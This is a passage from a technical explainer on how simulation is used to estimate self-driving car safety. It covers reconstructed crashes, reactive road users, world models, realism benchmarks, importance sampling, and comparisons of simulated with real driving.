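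These crashes had no sensor logs, so an outside engineering firm reconstructed them from police reports, photographs and any data the vehicles had stored. The firm did not know that the work was for Waymo or what its purpose was. Waymo then put its February 2021 driver in place of one human at a time. The driver replaced the initiator, whose unexpected action led to the crash, in 52 simulations, and the responder, who had to react, in the other 39.

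Swapping in the Waymo car could prevent a crash merely by changing the timing. If the original driver was going 20 miles per hour over the limit, a car that kept to the limit would reach the junction later, when the other vehicle might already have gone. The researchers therefore adjusted the Waymo car's starting point so that the two vehicles would still collide if neither reacted. The other vehicle took no evasive action in the simulation, which generally makes the test harder, because real drivers often brake or swerve at the last moment. Waymo ran each case five times and kept the worst result.

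| Role of the Waymo driver | Simulations | Collision avoided | Less severe | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 (100%) | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 39 | 32 (82%) | 4 (10%) | 3 (8%) |

In the three unchanged cases, another vehicle hit the car from behind. The four less severe collisions all involved a vehicle turning left across the car's path. In one, the Waymo driver cut its impact speed from 39 to 13 miles per hour, and the estimated risk of serious injury fell from 11% to 0.7%. In another, it cut its impact speed only from 43 to 35 miles per hour, and the risk fell from 48% to 37%.

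The perfect score as initiator shows only that Waymo's software did not repeat the human initiators' mistakes, such as running red lights, turning without a safe gap or drifting out of their lanes. A self-driving car may also cause crashes in ways that people do not, for example by failing to recognise an object. The study was unlikely to reveal such a failure because its simulated sensors performed at their typical level and the reconstructions mostly left out surrounding traffic that could have blocked the car's view.

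The responder result is more useful, because human drivers will keep making these mistakes around self-driving cars. It is also less certain. If we treat the 39 cases as a random sample, the 95% interval for the share avoided is 66% to 92%. Scanlon and colleagues add that some collisions were avoided by small margins, so slightly different speeds or positions could have changed the outcome.

These figures compare Waymo with the people who actually crashed, many of whom were impaired according to the police. A follow-up, *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, April 2026), uses a more demanding benchmark, a model of a sober human driver who is already looking at the danger. Its text dates from 2022 and uses the same Chandler crashes.

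The follow-up covered the 16 responder cases in which the Waymo driver had to brake or swerve urgently. Waymo's driver prevented 12 collisions and reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, while the human model prevented 10 and reduced the risk by 84%. The two-case difference is small, and the model's 10 successes suggest that much of Waymo's advantage over the original drivers came from being attentive. Scanlon and colleagues also helped the model by giving it the Waymo car's speed and position at the start of each conflict.

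### When other road users cannot react

In *ReactSim-Bench*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) used 2,636 recorded scenes to measure how often replayed traffic causes false collisions. They changed the self-driving car's speed, direction or position in the road so that other road users had to respond but had a reasonable way to avoid a collision. With replayed traffic, the car was in a collision in 83% of scenes. This rate is high because of how they chose the scenes, and it would be lower for ordinary departures from the log.

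Simulated road users that react can prevent many of these collisions. In the same test, the best learned model reduced collisions caused by other vehicles from 0.98 to 0.14 per scene. The remaining collisions are mostly faults of the simulator, since collisions in these scenes were meant to be avoidable. Some simulators make only vehicles reactive. In the nuPlan benchmark, described in *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), pedestrians and cyclists keep to their recorded paths because their behaviour is hard to model. A pedestrian in such a replay could walk into a car that had stopped somewhere it didn't stop in the recording.

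Simulating even a reactive road user requires assuming a reaction time, and that assumption can determine the result. Suppose a self-driving car and a car 18 metres behind it are both travelling at 15 metres per second (34 miles per hour). On the road, the operator took over and kept going, so the car behind never had to brake. In the replay, the self-driving car brakes to a stop at 6 metres per second squared, which takes 15² / (2 × 6) = 18.75 metres.

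If the car behind brakes equally hard, it needs the same 18.75 metres to stop, plus the distance it covers before its driver reacts. For a reaction time of t seconds, that extra distance is 15t metres. The cars avoid a collision only if 15t is less than the 18-metre gap, so t must be below 1.2 seconds.

| Assumption about the driver behind | Result |
|---|---|
| Repeats the recording and never brakes | Collision at 33 mph |
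| Reacts after 1.0 second | Stops 3 metres short |
| Reacts after 1.5 seconds | Collision at 16 mph |
| Reacts after 2.0 seconds | Collision at 27 mph |

The assumed reaction time also affects the severity of the collision. If the cars weigh the same and move together after the impact, each changes speed by half the impact speed, or about 8 miles per hour for the 1.5-second reaction and 13 for the 2-second one. Schwall and colleagues expected front airbags to deploy at a change of about 10 miles per hour or more. The same recorded event could therefore count as a miss, a minor collision or an airbag crash, and it is impossible to tell from the log which is right because the driver behind never had to react.

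People respond at different speeds depending on how a conflict develops, so a single reaction time would not suit all situations. Scanlon and colleagues note that the apparent growth of an approaching vehicle affects the response, and that it is often unclear when to start timing it. Waymo's models therefore base the response on how events depart from what the person expected. For simplicity, the 2020 results used one response per situation. Schwall and colleagues suggest using a range of responses instead. If 30% of drivers would take longer than 1.2 seconds in the example, the event would count as a 30% chance of a collision.

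One of the eight airbag-level events in the 2020 study depended on an assumption of this kind. Late at night, a vehicle was driving the wrong way in the Waymo car's lane. In the replay, the Waymo car stopped and the other vehicle hit it at 29 miles per hour. Waymo assumed that the other driver was badly impaired or tired and would not swerve. That assumption made Waymo's car look less safe, whereas assuming that the driver behind a braking Waymo car is alert would make it look safer.

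### When the car leaves its recorded path

Recorded sensor data become less valid the further the simulated car gets from the real car's position. If the simulated car brakes at 3 metres per second squared while the real car kept a steady speed, they are 1.5 metres apart after one second, 6 metres after two and 24 metres after four. The recorded camera images then show other vehicles at the wrong distances and may show objects that would be hidden from the new position. This is a good reason to keep replays short, and Waymo's takeover simulations covered only a few seconds.

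Developers can extend a replay by building a three-dimensional scene from the recording and generating new camera views. These views tend to get worse as the car moves sideways from its recorded path, because the original cameras did not record the scene from there. In *ReconDreamer#*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use a generative video model to repair them. At 6 metres from the recorded path, their method reduced a standard measure of image error by 15% compared with its predecessor. The repaired details are still partly invented, and Liu and colleagues warn that mistakes can become a lasting part of the reconstructed scene.

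A convincing image may still mislead the driver. *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (2026), which presents a German driving dataset, argues that ordinary image scores often miss small distortions that matter to a car's perception. It therefore tests whether a detector can still find traffic signs in views shifted by 1 to 3 metres. If a distorted sign causes the driver to miss a speed limit in a replay, the simulator is at fault.

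Running the whole event in an artificial world avoids these gaps in the recording. *BranchDrive* (Khanzada, Sridhar and Kwon, 2026) did this in the driving simulator CARLA. At each of 606 decision points, it compared an expert driver's action with 12 alternatives: accelerating, braking, steering left and steering right, each at three strengths. Each alternative lasted 2.5 seconds before the expert took back control.

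Even there, changing only one thing was difficult, because the researchers had to rerun each route from the beginning and could not guarantee that every hidden detail of the simulation was identical when the actions diverged. After checking for such differences and other faults, they kept 7,878 of 24,116 attempts, and they do not claim to have measured exact causal effects. The simulated events also lack the main advantage of a road log, because they never happened and their frequency in real traffic is unknown.

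## Generating conditions the fleet has not met

Replays cover only events that someone has recorded or reconstructed. A fleet that has never met a broken-down lorry facing the wrong way has no log of one to replay. Developers generate such conditions by altering recorded scenes, by producing new ones with a world model (a learned model that predicts how a scene unfolds), or by searching automatically for situations in which the driver fails.

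### Altering recorded scenes

An altered recording keeps a real street but changes what happens on it. Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (2026), in *CriticalScenes*, turned ordinary recordings into near-collisions as follows:

1. They rebuild the scene in three dimensions, with each vehicle as a separate object.
2. Their program picks a point on the self-driving car's recorded path, 5 to 15 seconds ahead, and a vehicle from the scene to act as the threat.
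3. It calculates a path that the other vehicle could physically steer, timed so that both reach the point together. If the self-driving car carries on as recorded, they collide.
4. It looks for a way out by braking or swerving, and rejects a moving head-on threat if the car has no room to swerve.
5. It generates new camera images, repairs their defects and checks that a detector can still find the threatening vehicle.

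The fourth step screens out tests that no car could survive. Of 1,060 attempts in 53 scenes, 979 gave the other vehicle a feasible path, and 188 finished scenarios passed all the filters.

The researchers then trained two driving models on 100 of these scenarios, mixed with ordinary driving. In a separate closed-loop test made up of collision-course scenarios, one model's collision rate fell from 52.7% to 28.2%. This may overstate the improvement, because they used the training stage at which closed-loop performance peaked. The other model improved only slightly, despite large gains in open-loop tests.

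This method gives precise control over where and when the vehicles meet, but it is limited to what the recording contains. For example, it can't add an animal that wasn't recorded, though it can move a parked car across the road.

### World models

A world model can add things that no recording contains. The Waymo World Model, announced in February 2026, builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that learned from a very large and varied collection of videos to generate scenes that respond to the user. Waymo trained it further to produce lidar data in the form its own sensors would record, so the driver can receive matching camera and lidar input from a place that does not exist. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture.

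Engineers can control a scene through driving actions, layout and text. Driving actions move the simulated car, so engineers can check, for example, whether the driver could safely have gone ahead instead of giving way. The layout sets the roads, traffic lights and behaviour of other road users. Text changes the weather or time of day, or describes a new scene. The model can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into the camera and lidar data that a Waymo car would have recorded there.

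In the motorway cut-in described earlier, layout control could shorten the gap and a text prompt could add rain. The rain would make the road look wet, but it would lengthen the braking distance only if the simulator's calculation of tyre grip changed too.

The British developer Wayve's world models, GAIA-1 and GAIA-2, also take video, text and driving actions as input, according to Sci-Tech Today's *Waymo Taps DeepMind’s Genie 3 to Build ‘Waymo World Model’* (2026). Waymo says that most of the industry, unlike Waymo, trains simulation models only on the developer's own driving. Training on general video should help a model depict an elephant, but it is less obviously useful for modelling how closely drivers follow each other on a Phoenix freeway, for which road logs are better evidence.

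The Decoder noted in *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* that Waymo's announcement included no benchmark results or independent evaluation. The strangest scenes are also the hardest to check. For example, Waymo has presumably never scanned an elephant on the road, so it has no real lidar reading to compare with the simulated one.

Small errors in position can also change the outcome. The cut-in ended with 1.7 metres to spare, so a model that placed the other car 2 metres too close would turn a near miss into a collision. Theocharous and colleagues chose reconstruction partly because generative models can invent details and offer less control over the position and timing of each vehicle.

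Errors can also build up in longer scenes. Google DeepMind's Genie 4, released in October 2026, keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as Genie 3, according to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google's new world model*. *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Google acknowledges objects and details can still drift. If a parked van disappears while the driver is passing it, the test measures how the driver reacts to a fault in the simulator. For longer scenes, such as two cars negotiating a narrow lane, Waymo has a variant that needs much less computing power and which it says remains realistic.

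### Training simulated road users

The road users in a generated scene also have to behave believably. Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* that simulated road users tend to be too accommodating if they follow simple rules, and never give way if they only replay recorded movements. Developers therefore train them on recordings of real road users.

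Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, describe the simplest method, behaviour cloning. The model π, with adjustable parameters θ, receives a recorded situation s<sub>i</sub> and proposes an action. Training reduces the average difference ℓ between that action and what the person actually did, a<sub>i</sub>:

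L(θ) = (1/N) Σ ℓ(π<sub>θ</sub>(s<sub>i</sub>), a<sub>i</sub>)

A cloned road user learns only from situations that people got into. In a simulation, its small errors lead it into unfamiliar situations, where it makes larger errors. Closed-loop training reduces this problem because the model also learns from the results of its own actions. Another approach is self-play, in which copies of a model learn by trial and error while driving among each other.

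### Scoring simulated road users for realism

Waymo set up the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge in 2023 to compare such models. Each entry receives 1.1 seconds of recorded traffic and simulates the next 8 seconds 32 times, with up to 128 road users. Every tenth of a second, each simulated road user must take account of what the others have done.

The challenge compares the simulations with the recording on nine measures. Four describe each road user's motion, namely speed, acceleration and their equivalents for turning. Three concern other objects (distance to the nearest one, time to collision, and collisions), and two concern the road (distance to its edge, and leaving it). For each measure, the scoring program sorts the simulated values into bins and looks up the share p<sub>t</sub> that fell into the same bin as the real value at time t. The score for that measure is:

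m = exp((1/T) Σ log p<sub>t</sub>)

Suppose the recorded car's speed falls into a bin with 50% of the simulated speeds at one moment and 20% at the next. The score over those two moments is √(0.5 × 0.2), or about 0.32. The final result is a weighted average over all measures and scenes.

Exact copies of the recorded traffic scored only 0.722 in 2023, because the bins combine values from the whole 8 seconds. The best entry scored 0.645, and road users that kept their speed and direction scored 0.287. The scale has since changed, so results from different years are not comparable. In the 2025 version, road users that keep their speed and direction score 0.399, according to *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026).

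A high realism score does not mean careful driving. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), the model with the highest realism score, 0.755, collided more often than models trained by self-play with a little human data, which scored 0.725. People do crash, so simulated traffic without collisions would be unrealistic, but some of the collisions in the data are not real.

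In *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, Cornelisse checked 5,000 recorded scenes and found that 4.2% of the trajectories included a collision and 16.3% left the road. She attributes the collisions almost entirely to labelling errors. Collisions and road departures now make up half the score, so these errors affect it heavily. A model that copied the recorded drivers exactly, except that it never collided or left the road, would score 0.72 and rank 35th out of 36.

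Cornelisse also found that the score depends little on how bad a failure is. Adding one collision to each of the 32 runs lowered the score from 0.82 to 0.57, while adding a collision at every moment of a single run barely changed it.

The challenge also includes no camera or lidar data, and nothing can enter the scene after the start, so a child cannot run out from behind a van. Montali and colleagues add that the recordings contain few rare events, and that some entries discarded simulated futures with collisions, which in a safety test could hide crashes that the self-driving car caused. A good score is therefore evidence of realistic ordinary traffic, but only weak evidence of how people behave in the seconds before a crash.

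Testers also need to direct simulated road users, for example to make one cut in at 12 metres. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* presents a model that allows this and scores 0.7145, but most top-ranked models do not allow it. Learned models also need far more computing power than rule-based ones. SUMO, a widely used rule-based simulator, scored 0.653 in the 2024 version, according to *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025).

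### Searching for failures

Realistic traffic is mostly uneventful, so most runs of a faithful simulation reveal little. An adversarial search instead controls the surroundings to make the driver fail. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained a program to control the eight vehicles nearest to a simulated self-driving car. Every tenth of a second, the program could make each vehicle change lanes or apply one of 31 levels of acceleration and braking. It received 20 points for a crash and none otherwise.

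In one crash it found, three vehicles surrounded the car, one cutting in ahead while the other two closed in from behind. Real drivers rarely coordinate like that, and perhaps no driver could have escaped. *Dynasto* (2026) tries to avoid such results by rewarding only failures that meet its definition of valid. It trains a single opponent on a two-lane road and compares the gap between the vehicles with a safe distance, which depends on how hard each can brake. The opponent should then gain nothing by simply ramming the car.

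A single valid failure proves that the driver has a weakness, and engineers can start fixing it without knowing how common it is. The number of failures found depends on how long and how effectively the program searches, so it does not measure the crash rate on real roads.

### From dangerous tests to a crash rate

To estimate a crash rate, evaluators must account for how often each situation occurs on the road. Suppose another car cuts in dangerously once in 100,000 miles, and the driver collides in 20 of 1,000 simulated cut-ins. The estimate is (1/100,000) × (20/1,000), or 0.2 collisions per million miles. Simulating ordinary traffic would take about 100 million miles to produce the same 20 collisions.

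With only 20 collisions, sampling error alone gives a 95% interval of about 0.12 to 0.31 collisions per million miles. More runs would narrow the interval, but they would not correct a mistake in the cut-in frequency. If such cut-ins happen once in 20,000 miles, the true rate is 1 collision per million miles, five times the estimate.

Evaluators can also run the most dangerous cut-ins more often than they occur and then correct for this, a method called *importance sampling*. Let p(x) be the real probability of situation x, q(x) its probability in the tests, and C(x) equal 1 if the driver crashes and 0 if not. The crash probability is then:

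P(crash) = Σ p(x)C(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × C(x)

Each simulated crash therefore has a weight of p(x)/q(x). A crash in a situation 25 times as common in the tests as on the road has a weight of 1/25, or 0.04. The following invented figures apply this weighting to the 1,000 cut-ins.

| Gap when the other car cuts in | Share of real cut-ins | Test runs | Weight | Collisions | Weighted collisions |
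|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 90% | 100 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Medium | 8% | 400 | 0.2 | 20 | 4 |
| Tight | 2% | 500 | 0.04 | 400 | 16 |
| Total | 100% | 1,000 | | 420 | 20 |

The driver crashed in 42% of the tests, but the weighted crash rate is 2%, as before. If wide gaps are harmless, this estimate is as precise as one from about 22,000 cut-ins sampled in their natural proportions.

Testing mainly the dangerous cases saves effort only if the evaluators are right about which cases are dangerous. By the rule of three, 100 wide-gap runs without a collision are still consistent with a collision rate of up to 3%. Wide gaps make up 90% of real cut-ins, so they could add up to 2.7 percentage points to an estimated overall collision rate of 2%.

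*Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) describes earlier uses of importance sampling for lane changes and car-following. The method is harder to apply to longer drives through traffic because they involve many decisions by many vehicles.

### Dense reinforcement learning

Feng and colleagues extended the method to whole stretches of traffic. In their tests, most vehicles behave as people do in recorded traffic, but at selected moments a learned program makes one of them do something dangerous. Suppose the probability that a human driver would cut in at a given moment is 1 in 10,000, and the program raises it to 1 in 10. A crash in that run then has a weight of 0.001. If the program raises the probability of several manoeuvres, their weights are multiplied together.

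Training the program is difficult because very few moments in traffic affect whether there is a crash. Dense reinforcement learning removes the uneventful moments and joins the critical ones, so the program learns only from those. In the eight-vehicle search, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. The program's reward depends on how precise the crash estimate will be, so it does not simply learn to cause as many crashes as possible.

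The basic experiment used 400-metre drives on a simulated two-lane highway. The driver crashed in 0.32% of these tests, compared with 0.000016% in natural simulated traffic. After weighting, the two methods gave the same crash rate, within the experiment's precision. Feng and colleagues checked this by running about 234 million tests in natural traffic.

| Setting | Tests needed in natural traffic | Tests needed with the method |
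|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 metres | 190 million | 91,000 |
| Three-lane highway, 25 kilometres | 1.7 million | 1,800 |
| Real car, highway test track | 25 million | 156 |
| Real car, urban test track | 21 million | 117 |

These are the numbers of tests needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, at 90% confidence. In natural traffic, that takes about 30 crashes. With the method, the 400-metre tests produced roughly 290, because crashes with unequal weights each provide less information. On the test tracks, a real car running the open-source driving software Autoware responded to virtual vehicles added to its surroundings.

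In one version of the training, the program learned from tests that it had chosen itself. It caused more and more crashes, but the weighted estimate of the crash rate came out too low. A test that looks more demanding can therefore make a car seem safer than it is. Feng and colleagues avoided this problem by collecting the training data with a fixed set of rules.

The study was an important demonstration, but its estimates are accurate for real roads only if its simulated traffic matches real traffic. Feng and colleagues call the estimates unbiased in the limited sense that, on average, they match those from natural traffic in the same simulator.

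### Later tests of a complete driver

The Michigan group that developed the method later built it into a simulation platform, which *TeraSim* (2025) describes. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, used the platform to test a newer version of Autoware. Before they added the driver, the simulated traffic produced 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in real crash data from Michigan. Some of this agreement is by design, because the platform uses real data to set how often dangerous behaviour occurs (*TeraSim*).

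Autoware crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. At that rate, about 10,000 miles of ordinary simulated traffic would produce 30 crashes, so the result hardly depended on accelerated testing, which is most useful for drivers that seldom crash. Autoware is research software, and its result is not evidence about Waymo's driver.

The simulation also revealed a fault the testers had not been looking for. When another vehicle edged into a small roundabout at a particular position, Autoware replanned its path and then got stuck. The developers fixed the fault after Liu and colleagues reported it.

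Liu and colleagues also gave Autoware a driving test, in which it passed 6 of 14 types of situation. It avoided a collision in all 50 cases where a pedestrian used a crosswalk, but failed 26 of the 33 where a pedestrian crossed elsewhere. These results reveal a serious weakness, but they are not a crash rate, because the test deliberately included more of the difficult cases.

### Missing frequencies and missing hazards

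The frequencies needed for weighting are hardest to obtain for the most dangerous events. For the cut-in part of the driving test, Liu and colleagues found 11,701 cut-ins in a public dataset. Their high-risk category covers cut-ins that require harder braking than people used in 99% of those recorded, which leaves only about 117 recorded events as a guide to the most dangerous feasible cases.

To estimate risk per mile, an evaluator needs to know how often the driver under test will meet the situations it handles badly. Human crash statistics don't provide this, because they record how often people crash. Michigan's crash records, for example, don't show how often a car edges into a roundabout at the exact position that confused Autoware. A developer may have no usable frequency at all for a generated scene with an elephant, so the developer can use the scene to find faults but not to calculate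 a risk per mile.

Importance sampling also requires every situation that could cause a crash to have some chance of appearing in the tests, as Feng and colleagues state. A hazard with no chance of appearing adds nothing to the estimated crash rate, however common it is on the road, and more runs will not reveal the omission. Feng and colleagues mainly varied the other vehicles and the shape of the road, so their results do not cover crashes caused by fog or a dirty sensor.

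Automatic search can find combinations that nobody had thought of, as it did with the roundabout fault, but only among what the simulator can vary. World models greatly widen that range, but someone still has to request a scene, supply a video or set up a program that generates scenes. A hazard that none of these methods produces remains untested.

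## Experiments comparing simulated with real driving

A simulated test is evidence about road safety only if the driver would have behaved in much the same way on the road. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, describe two ways it can mislead. A simulator that is easier than the road hides real failures, which gives false confidence. If the simulator instead adds failures, engineers get false alarms and spend time on faults the car does not have. The most direct check is to run the same release through the same event in the real world and in simulation.

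### Waabi's paired tests

Waabi, the Canadian truck developer, does this with recordings from its trucks on public highways. Its founder, Raquel Urtasun, described the method in *Simulator realism* (2025):

1. Engineers turn the recording of a real drive into a digital copy of the scene, with the same traffic, weather, light and road surface.
2. The simulation starts from a moment in the recording. The release that drove the real truck then drives the simulated one in closed loop, and the other vehicles react to it.
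3. After about 20 seconds, the engineers compare the paths of the two trucks.

The comparison produces a realism score:

Realism score = (1 − average relative distance) × 100

Waabi reported a score of 99.7% for its simulator. In TTNews' *Waabi Says Virtual Robotrucks Give Real-World Results*, Urtasun explains that when a truck travels 30 metres, the simulation predicts where everything will be to within 10 centimetres. The company ran many thousands of these short comparisons between simulated and real driving.

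Pairing real drives with simulated ones is a stricter test than comparing overall statistics. Urtasun gives the example of a truck that brakes hard equally often on the road and in simulation. On the road it might be braking for scraps of tyre, and in simulation for pedestrians who are not there. The totals would match even though the simulator had reproduced none of the real faults.

Even so, a high score is weak evidence that the simulation is accurate in emergencies. Urtasun's post does not define "relative", but the 30-metre example suggests that Waabi divides the gap between the two paths by the distance travelled. If so, for a truck that covers 600 metres in 20 seconds at 30 metres per second, a 0.3% error is 1.8 metres, which is more than the 1.7 metres to spare at the end of the motorway cut-in described earlier.

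Averaging can also hide a serious mismatch. Suppose the real truck brakes at 4 metres per second squared for the last two seconds of a run and the simulated truck does not brake. The simulated truck ends up 8 metres too far ahead and travelling 18 miles per hour too fast. But the average gap over the whole run is only 27 centimetres, so the score would still be above 99.9%.

Waabi's five published examples score between 99.0% and 99.8%, and all show routine driving. The truck changes lanes to give room to a vehicle on the shoulder, takes an exit, passes a slower truck and twice makes way for merging traffic. TTNews mentions that the tests also included hard braking, but Waabi has not published separate scores for it. Urtasun's post does not give the number of tests or the spread of their scores, so an average of 99.7% could mean that every run was off by 0.3%, or that 97 runs in 100 matched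 exactly and three were off by 10%.

Jamie Shotton, chief scientist at Wayve, told TTNews that the match was a strong result but that "without technical details, its significance is unclear". That uncertainty matters because Waabi plans to use the simulator as part of its safety evidence for regulators. Wayve makes a similar claim about its own world model, GAIA-3. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that simulated tests with GAIA-3 closely mirrored real driving in early studies.

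### Combining road and simulated measurements

A simulator can be useful even if it does not closely match real driving. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a study from NVIDIA, uses simulated runs to make a road measurement more precise.

Suppose a developer wants to know how close its car comes to the nearest vehicle at intersections, on average. Road tests give this distance, F, for n events. The developer simulates the same n events and measures the distance again, G. It also simulates k further events, such as ones from older logs, for which the current release has no road result. Their simulated distances are G′. The estimate of the road average is:

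μ̂ = (1/n) Σ (F<sub>i</sub> − βG<sub>i</sub>) + (1/k) Σ βG′<sub>j</sub>

This estimate is the road average plus a correction scaled by β. Suppose the average distance is 10 metres on the road, 9 metres in simulations of the same events and 8 metres in the extra simulations. The road events probably involved larger distances than usual, which would make the road average too high. If β is 0.9, the estimate becomes 10 + 0.9 × (8 − 9) = 9.1 metres.

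Statisticians call G a *control variate*. If every simulated distance were 2 metres too long, the error would appear in both simulated averages and cancel out. The method instead needs events with a large distance in simulation to have a large one on the road too. The correlation ρ measures how consistently they do. With the best choice of β, the variance of the estimate is:

Var(μ̂) = (1/n) × [1 − ρ² × k/(k + n)] × Var(F)

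Road tests alone would give a variance of Var(F)/n, so the square bracket is the share of that variance that remains when simulated runs are added. If the squared correlation is 0.5 (a correlation of about 0.71) and there are enough simulated runs that k/(k + n) is almost 1, the bracket is about 0.5. The variance is then roughly halved, so 200 road tests with simulation are about as precise as 400 without it.

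The table gives the number of road tests that would match the precision of 400 road tests without simulation.

| Correlation between simulation and road | 400 extra simulations | 2,000 extra simulations | Unlimited simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 382 | 370 | 364 |
| 0.71 | 283 | 220 | 200 |
| 0.9 | 175 | 90 | 76 |

If the correlation is low, extra simulations save almost no road testing, however many the developer runs.

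Luo and colleagues tried the method on logs of an end-to-end driving model driving a car on real roads. For each event, they replayed 2 seconds of the recording and then let the model drive in the simulator for 8 seconds. They had 138 paired events and 781 extra simulations at intersections, and 75 paired events and 423 extra simulations on curves. Correlations were above 0.9 for both the distance to the nearest vehicle and the distance from the centre of the lane.

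The variance fell by 70% to 83%. At intersections, the estimated average distance to the nearest vehicle changed from 10.6 to 9.6 metres, and its standard error fell from about 1.0 to 0.4 metres. Road tests alone would have needed about 807 events for the same precision. With this number of extra simulations, even a perfect correlation could have reduced the variance by only 85%.

Some of that correlation probably comes from the surroundings rather than the driver. If the nearest vehicle was 30 metres away in the recording, it will still be far away after 8 seconds in simulation, even if the simulated car brakes a little too late. A high correlation for this measure therefore does not show that the simulator reproduces the driver's mistakes.

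NVIDIA advertises a variance reduction of up to 83% for its AlpaSim simulator, which matches the best of the study's four results. The figure measures how much more precise an average becomes, not how accurate the simulator is or what share of its safety tests a developer can skip.

The method helped little with a four-legged robot, whose errors in following speed commands had a correlation of only 0.07 between simulation and reality. Adding 400 simulated runs to 200 paired ones left the variance almost unchanged. Luo and colleagues then trained a small model to predict the real error from the simulated error and the command. This raised the correlation to 0.62, but it used up 50 of the 200 pairs, and the variance fell by only about 6%.

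Sim2Val estimates averages, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that an average may miss safety-critical behaviour. A car that usually keeps 9.6 metres from other vehicles may still hit one occasionally. A collision rate is also an average, with each event counted as 1 or 0, so the formula applies to it in principle. But if none of the 138 road events ends in a collision, F does not vary and there is no way to learn whether simulated collisions predict real ones. The method therefore helps least with the rare events that make road testing slow.

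The formula also assumes that the road events and the extra simulations are random samples of the same driving. Developers often save the interesting events, and including too many difficult ones in the extra simulations would bias the estimate.

### Agreement between two benchmarks

Many studies compare one artificial test with another, which is much cheaper than comparing either with real driving. For example, *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, described earlier, reports a rank correlation of 0.90 between open-loop NAVSIM scores and closed-loop Bench2Drive scores. That figure comes from only eight systems, so its 95% interval runs from roughly 0.5 to 0.98.

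The rankings differed most for a cautious system called SafeDrive, which came third in the open-loop test and fifth in the closed-loop one. Closed-loop scores also vary by about 5 points when the same system repeats the test, enough to reverse the order of systems with similar scores. The older open-loop measure, distance from the recorded path, matched the closed-loop results much less closely. Its correlation with the closed-loop score across seven systems was −0.36, which has the expected sign, since a smaller error should go with a better score, but was not statistically significant.

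*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) presents a two-stage test intended to make open-loop testing more like closed-loop testing without running a full simulation. In the first stage, the driver plans the next 4 seconds from a real recorded scene. In the second, it plans again from several nearby positions where it might have ended up, using camera views generated in advance.

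The second stage gives most weight to the positions closest to where the first plan ended. At a distance of d metres, the weight is proportional to exp(−d²/0.2). A position half a metre away counts 29% as much as an exact match, and one a metre away counts less than 1%. The final score is the first-stage score multiplied by the weighted average from the second stage, so a driver needs to do well in both stages to score well overall.

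Cao and colleagues compared these scores with closed-loop results from the nuPlan simulator for 83 planners. A planner is the part of a driving system that chooses the path. Thirty-seven of the planners followed written rules and 46 had learned from data. The test used 244 recorded scenes and 4,164 generated positions. The scores had a correlation of 0.89 with the closed-loop results, compared with 0.83 for a single-stage test, and each scene needed 13 runs of the planner instead of 80.

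The 83 planners varied widely in quality, and some simply kept a constant motion. Separating a crude planner from a good one is easier than telling which of two similar releases is safer, which is the comparison a developer usually has to make. The planners also received the true positions of surrounding objects, so the correlation is not evidence that the generated camera views were good enough.

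Cao and colleagues checked the generated images separately with one camera-based driving model. When they replaced real images with generated ones from the same positions, the model's score for recognising roads, walkways and vehicles fell from 46.0 to 37.6, but its planning score fell only from 62.3 to 61.0. This suggests that the generated images kept most of what that model needed for planning, although another model might rely on details missing from them.

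Neither study measured agreement between simulated and real driving, and Cao and colleagues say so explicitly. Two simulators can agree because they share the same error. For example, if other drivers always brake promptly in both simulators, both will rate a car as safe even if it brakes too sharply in front of an inattentive driver.

Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality and found that 132 made a direct or matched comparison between the two, and 76 used full-size vehicles. Only 34 reported safety outcomes such as collisions or near misses, while 107 measured how well simulated sensor data matched real data. Better sensor data may make a simulated test more reliable, but checking this requires comparing simulated and real test results.

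### Repeating simulated failures on a test track

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) compares simulated with real driving using a full-size car. The car was a Lincoln MKZ running Apollo 3.5, a version of Baidu's open-source driving software now long out of date. The car had to turn right at an intersection while a pedestrian stepped into the road, hesitated and walked on.

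The researchers built a digital copy of GoMentum Station, a test site in California, and simulated 1,294 versions of the event in it. They varied when the pedestrian started, how far the pedestrian walked before hesitating, and how long the pedestrian paused. They counted a run as unsafe if the car's centre came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian's centre, which happened in about 2% of runs. They then repeated seven of these versions on the real track with a pedestrian dummy on a moving platform.

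| Result in simulation | Runs on the track | Unsafe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe cases | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 5 | 0 |

In one of the five unsafe runs that the simulation had predicted, the car failed to detect the dummy for at least a second and then hit it. The simulation was useful for choosing tests. If the runs were independent, a difference this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

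Simulation was much less reliable for predicting a single result. Three of the eight predicted failures did not happen on the track, and with so few runs, the true share of predicted failures that occur in real driving could be from 24% to 91%. One version was safe in simulation, with a smallest distance of 5.85 metres, but the real car came within 1.94 metres. In another version, the distance varied from 3 to 14 metres across five attempts on the track.

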